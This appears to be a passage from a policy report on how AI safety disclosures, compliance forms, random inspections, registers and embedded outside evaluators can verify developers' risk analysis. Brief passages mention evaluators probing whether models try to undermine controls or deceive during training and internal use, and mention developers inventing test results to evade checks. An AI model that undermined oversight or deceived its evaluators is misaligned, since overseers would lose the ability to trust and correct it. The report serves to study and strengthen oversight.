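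Poor records are still a problem. If the two engineers who remember the age test leave, their successors may put the graduation dates back. Better records would address that risk, but a company with an excellent file and no tests still has to do the analysis.

### Trying the checks on public answers

Developers' answers to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, show how much a reader can judge from public documents. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run the initiative's voluntary reporting framework since February 2025. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as risk evaluation, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. Most of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* have an open text box. Respondents tick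 a box at the end to confirm that their answers are accurate, but the OECD doesn't verify them.

Question 2b resembles the second check because it asks how testing informs "actions to address identified risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in April 2025. The table compares their answers to this question and two others.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1c: How does it test whether a model is ready to move beyond development? | Several paragraphs, with examples and links to reports on particular models | A reference to a section of its Transparency Hub |
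| 1d: Does it use incident reports to help identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| 2b: How does testing inform action? | Several paragraphs on its general approach | A reference to the same section of the hub |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says in its answer to question 2b that evaluations inform safeguards, model tuning and release decisions, and that findings from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts". The answer doesn't name a model, a finding or a decision. A developer that had done no analysis could have written much the same, so the answer gives a reviewer little evidence that OpenAI did any.

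Anthropic's report of the same name answers 2b in one sentence, which refers readers to the risk assessment section of the company's website. By August 2025, that section listed nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ", such as red-teaming and consulting experts, but gave no results and no example of a decision that testing had changed (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's worse-looking answer isn't good evidence of worse analysis. Elsewhere in its submission, the company directs readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it says its system cards contain the results of safety evaluations. Anthropic's whole submission ran to 10 pages, compared with 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft, according to the appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer who scored submissions by length would penalise Anthropic for not repeating material it had already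 published. Repeating it would have taken staff time without adding any analysis.

OpenAI's answer to 1c is more useful because a reader can trace some of it. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking a total of 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch, and it linked to the model's system card. It also named METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that had tested its o1 model and could contradict a false account. But a reader can trace the claims only as far as OpenAI's own publications, and the public can't inspect all the red-teamers' transcripts.

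Readers can't tell the companies apart by their required answers to question 1d. Google also answered "yes", but used the comments box to describe how it collects user feedback, rewards people who report vulnerabilities and shares information with other developers. Unlike the required answer, those comments give readers something to check.

Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the 24 submissions that the OECD had received by late November 2025. Most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. Some gave links instead of answers. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not exactly what it does. They also observe that companies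 under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more, and rely on documents they have already published.

The OECD (2025) was more positive about the first 20 submissions, reporting that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Nobody had verified the answers it relied on, so this finding is better evidence of what organisations say they do than of their actual practice.

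Some participants did benefit from filling in the form. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites feedback that the process helped organisations coordinate internally and build capacity. Bogen and colleagues likewise describe it as a way to clarify responsibilities and find gaps. A company that discovers a gap while answering a question has done some real analysis because of the form, even if its published answer is bland. But these are the impressions of volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the exercise. The framework also carries no fines, so the vague answers don't show how the same companies would write for an authority that can punish them.

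In May 2026 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which it described as simpler and more structured than the first version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since filed new reports, which the OECD published on 2 October. The new version replaces many of the open questions with lists of boxes to tick. One list offers more than a dozen ways to identify risks, including red-teaming and incident reports. The lists make answers easier to compare, but a large developer can probably tick most of the boxes truthfully, so its answers will show little about how well it does any of these things.

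The new version drops 2b as a separate question and asks who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place first. This is a better question for the first and fifth checks because a reviewer can compare the stated procedure with the records of a particular release. But a developer can still answer it without mentioning any release that was delayed or changed because of the evidence.

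Organisations can use an optional field to estimate their staff time and annual expense on compliance. If enough of them fill it in, researchers will know how much time and money compliance takes, but not how much risk analysis it displaces.

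## Choosing forms, checks and penalties that reward analysis

A reviewer can trace a claim to its evidence only if the law makes the developer state the claim and hand over the evidence. The table compares the main choices in writing such a law.

| Choice | How it could reward analysis | Main cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Staff write less, and officials read more of each file | Some useful answers disappear | Neglect whatever the form no longer covers |
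| Reasons and evidence links beside each answer | An answer with no work behind it takes longer to fake | More writing, and secrets to protect | Generate the reasons with software, or link to a long report that doesn't support them |
| Questions that vary between reports | Polishing a known set of answers is no longer enough | Harder to compare developers | Prepare stock answers to every likely question |
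| Random deep checks | Invented results may come to light | Skilled inspectors | Word claims too vaguely to check |
| Penalties for misleading statements | False answers become expensive | Legal review and cautious wording | Disclose less |
| Minimum content for frameworks | Vague promises no longer satisfy the law | The rules may go out of date | Meet the minimum and stop |
| Independent standard-setters | Developers don't decide alone how much analysis is enough | Delay and weaker democratic control | Fill the committees, or choose the most lenient body |
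| Protected channels for staff | People who know that a file is empty can report it | Investigating mistaken reports | Let few people see the evidence |

Nobody has tested any of these forms, checks or penalties by comparing AI developers with and without them. The evidence comes from other industries, from the first disputes over AI safety reports and from arithmetic.

### What fixed fields do well

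If regulators replaced forms with free prose, omissions would be harder to see and duties harder to enforce. Journalists could report that developers had left gaps in their summaries of training content because the EU's template specified what belonged there. SB 53 requires a summary of results without specifying its contents, so OpenAI and its critics can argue over whether the company's system cards left anything out. If the law had required a risk tier for loss of control, leaving it blank would have settled that question.

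Fixed fields also make results easier to compare and reuse. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a standard summary of evaluations in every Model Report. It would state which version of the model the developer tested, what access the evaluators had, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used, which hazards they covered and any known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether to accept the evaluation or commission another. Developers could still choose their own evaluation methods.

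Using one core report for several regulators could save small firms a lot of work. Suppose a safety report takes 200 hours, 150 of which go into material that every regulator wants. Five separate reports take 1,000 hours, while one shared core with five 50-hour annexes takes 400. The saving matters most to a developer with a single compliance officer, though managers still decide whether to spend the 600 hours saved on analysis.

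Outside reviewers also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits too early, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Better fields would help with that, but not with her other objection, that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. For that risk, a precise number in a field could be worse than a paragraph on what the developer doesn't know.

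### How much detail to require

The usual argument against detailed rules is that advances in AI will make them obsolete. Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the technology's complexity, opacity and speed make it "almost impossible to specify in any detail" what developers should have to do. She notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report red-teaming results but didn't specify which tests to run. xAI's decision to drop its limit on dishonest answers after ten months also supports the argument.

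California's government is considering firmer rules anyway. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report published on 18 November recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that independent testing be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

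The two positions conflict less if the law fixes what developers must report and leaves the tests and pass marks open. A 2023 law that required the model version, the number of attempts and the test conditions would need hardly any changes now, while one that named a particular benchmark would be useless. A comparable minimum for frameworks would be to name the measure, the result that would change the company's decision, the person who decides and what happens next. Developers could still set generous limits, but they could no longer satisfy the law by promising only "appropriate" safeguards. The low scores that reviewers gave the 2025 frameworks show that there was room for improvement, but not that a legal minimum would produce better analysis.

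In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list early choices that will shape California's oversight for years, including how detailed frameworks are, which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports. They recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They see SB 53 as a first step that will mainly produce evidence for later laws.

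The contributors know the subject unusually well, but several now work for organisations with a stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's safety tests.

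Even good fields need regular review. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to SB 53's key definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change them directly. That would have been faster but given one office more power. Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. They suggest watching for results that suddenly reach the maximum or stop differing between developers.

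Regulators can use the same signs to prune a form. If 29 of 30 developers give the same answer, officials probably learn little from that field about who did the analysis. It may still be worth keeping if the thirtieth answer would start an investigation, or if a false answer would be easy to punish. Officials can delete any other field if its answer wouldn't change what they do. That test is a better guide than a target for the number of cuts, like the one the EU set for its sustainability datapoints.

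### Questions, spot checks and penalties

Developers can rehearse a fixed set of questions, so an authority might keep a common core and draw the rest at random. Suppose it has 40 follow-up questions and asks each developer four of them at short notice. A developer that has prepared answers to ten has about a 0.2% chance of being asked only those. With 30 prepared answers, the chance rises to 30%. Random questions work even if the developer has seen the whole list. The drawback is that two developers will rarely answer the same four questions. Language models can also write a good answer to an unexpected question within minutes, so the questions should require records that ought to exist already, such as the log of a failed test.

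A developer could also register its records as it creates them. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. If a developer sent the authority the hash of each test log on the day of the test, the authority would learn nothing about the log's contents but could later check whether the log had been changed. The number of hashes would also show roughly how many tests the developer had run, so it couldn't hand over one good result and deny that there were others. Hashes can't show that a log was genuine in the first place, so someone still has to rerun some tests.

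Inspectors can check a random sample of a report's claims instead of all of them. Suppose a report contains 40 claims and four have no support. An inspector who traces five claims at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the four, and one who traces ten has a 70% chance. If tracing a claim takes three days, checking ten claims from each of 30 frontier reports a year would take 900 working days, or about four full-time inspectors. The AI Office could afford that. The same check on 5,000 high-risk systems would need nearly 700 inspectors, so authorities there would have to sample the files first, and the chance of catching any one company might then be too low to deter faking.

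Penalties for misleading statements can also make honest developers say less. Suppose a careful company thinks each specific claim has a 1% chance of looking misleading in hindsight. A report with 100 such claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does, while a report with ten has a 10% chance. The company's lawyers will prefer the shorter report. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this problem, and a rule-maker can reduce it further by penalising missing answers too. A modest penalty may be enough for an omission from a required field, since it is visible immediately. False answers need a much larger penalty because they may never be discovered.

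### Registration and regulatory markets

Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and one of four experts who advised on California's November report, would start with a register. She first proposed in 2023, with Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, that developers be required to register their most advanced models with the government before offering them in the country. Developers would disclose, in confidence, the computing power and data used in training, the number of parameters, the tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They could face penalties for fraud or missing information, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

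Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. The form would then carry a penalty that a large developer couldn't dismiss as it might a small fine. But developers would have to disclose only the tests they had run and the risks they knew about, so a developer that avoided looking for dangers would have less to report. The register would also need to show these gaps, for example by requiring developers to list the major risks they haven't tested for.

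Her second proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, deals with who decides how much analysis is enough. Hadfield argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements, and that when they leave the job to companies and industry committees, private actors decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government would set the required outcome, for example that a model not make a biological weapon easier to develop than existing methods and tools do. Licensed private firms would turn that outcome into tests and procedures, and each developer would have to choose one of these firms and follow its requirements. The government would supervise the firms and could withdraw their licences.

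Competition could lead to better tests, since a firm that finds a cheaper way to detect a danger would win customers. It could also favour whichever firm is easiest to satisfy, and only a government that can tell whether the outcome has been achieved can guard against that. For recruitment software, officials could submit paired applications and measure the age gap themselves. For catastrophic risks, they could not tell from years without a disaster whether a firm was strict or lenient. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for the risks that SB 53 covers.

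California has begun to build something similar. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that the new Senate Bill 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to verify AI systems. Developers don't have to use them. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court may consider the verification but isn't bound by it. The state has until May 2027 to publish its approval criteria. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029, but doesn't require anyone to hire them.

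### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but its point about timing is correct.

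Companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and in November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of these arrangements.

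| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Part of its staff for six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine controls during training, evaluation and internal use | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
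| Scope | Broad, because access resembles an employee's | Agreed with OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, though OpenAI can request a delay | Transluce, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

The details come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to learn what it was not allowed to see.

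These teams check the underlying work in a way that a review of a finished report can't. In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the danger of Claude automating AI research. It published an original and an updated review, and it expected Anthropic to change the public report as the update anticipated. That kind of review can correct a weak argument, but Apollo's team can look for dangerous behaviour that was never reported, and Transluce's can find out whether a reassuring score came from a poor test.

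Redactions limit what the public gains. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows. That would matter less if a public authority received the full version, which a law could require.

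Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law and the bank can't remove them.

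OpenAI's pilot is also narrower than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and the investigations but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge.

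A law could give evaluators permanent access and let an authority choose them. A 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out. A new requirement should state how deep the check must go, because "audit" can refer to checks of very different depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

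Deep access takes a lot of staff time. Apollo's pilot uses two person-years to study one kind of risk at one company. Doing the same at 15 developers would take 30 person-years, and Christoph notes that few qualified evaluators exist. Embedded teams therefore suit a handful of frontier developers. They would overwhelm a start-up that sells recruitment software. A random check of the start-up's paired tests would achieve more with far less work.

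### Employees who know

Employees often know whether a test took place, even if nobody inspects the company. Suppose five people know that a company invented a result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 23%, well above the 10–15% that would have deterred the company in the earlier example. In practice, a single dismissal can frighten all five, so their decisions aren't independent. This is why protecting employees from retaliation matters more than having a reporting channel.

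SB 53 protects only some of these people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Because the law focuses on staff whose job concerns critical safety risks, it may not cover a technical writer who is told to describe a test that never happened. Extending protection to anyone who helps prepare a required report, including contractors, would place little burden on developers with nothing to hide. Officials would receive some mistaken complaints, but they could quickly check any that named a particular test.

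### One duty, rewritten

For the risk of cyberattacks, a rule-maker could replace SB 53's open duty to summarise risk assessments with five fields. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and dates | Final version, tested 3–14 March; staff began using it on 20 March | Readers can see whether the test came before the decision |
| Result and conditions | Broke into a simulated company network in 26 of 100 attempts, each lasting eight hours, with safeguards off | The sample size is visible, and someone else can repeat the test |
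| Limit set beforehand | More than 40 successes would have delayed internal use; set on 2 February | The company can't choose the limit after seeing the result |
| Decision changed | Coding agents got access nine days late, after engineers added monitoring | A real change is hard to invent without leaving contradictory records |
| Main gap | No tests of attacks on industrial equipment | Officials learn about a risk that the other fields don't cover |

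The form has no yes/no question about whether an assessment took place and no "low" or "medium" rating, because readers learn more from the test result. "None" is an acceptable answer in the fourth field if the company explains why. The law should state that admitting a gap isn't a violation in itself, or companies will fill the fifth field with trivial ones. If an entry could help an attacker, the company would publish a shorter version and send the full one to the state.

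After the company files the report, the state picks one of the five entries at random, and the company has five working days to hand over the records behind it. If a company invents one entry in each of four reports a year, the state has a 59% chance of picking at least one of them that year. Checking every entry would be more certain but take five times as much work.

If the state picks the test result, an outside evaluator reruns 20 attempts on the same version. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60% and the company made up the 26%. The rerun would produce ten or more successes 87% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if the 26% were accurate. A smaller lie, such as reporting 26% when the true rate is 35%, would usually go undetected, so the evaluator should run more attempts when a result is close to the limit.

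Even with the fields and the rerun, the company could have set its limit at 40 because it expected a score well below that. But every developer would have to state its limit in the same place, so if a competitor had chosen 15 for a similar test, an official could ask the company to justify the difference.
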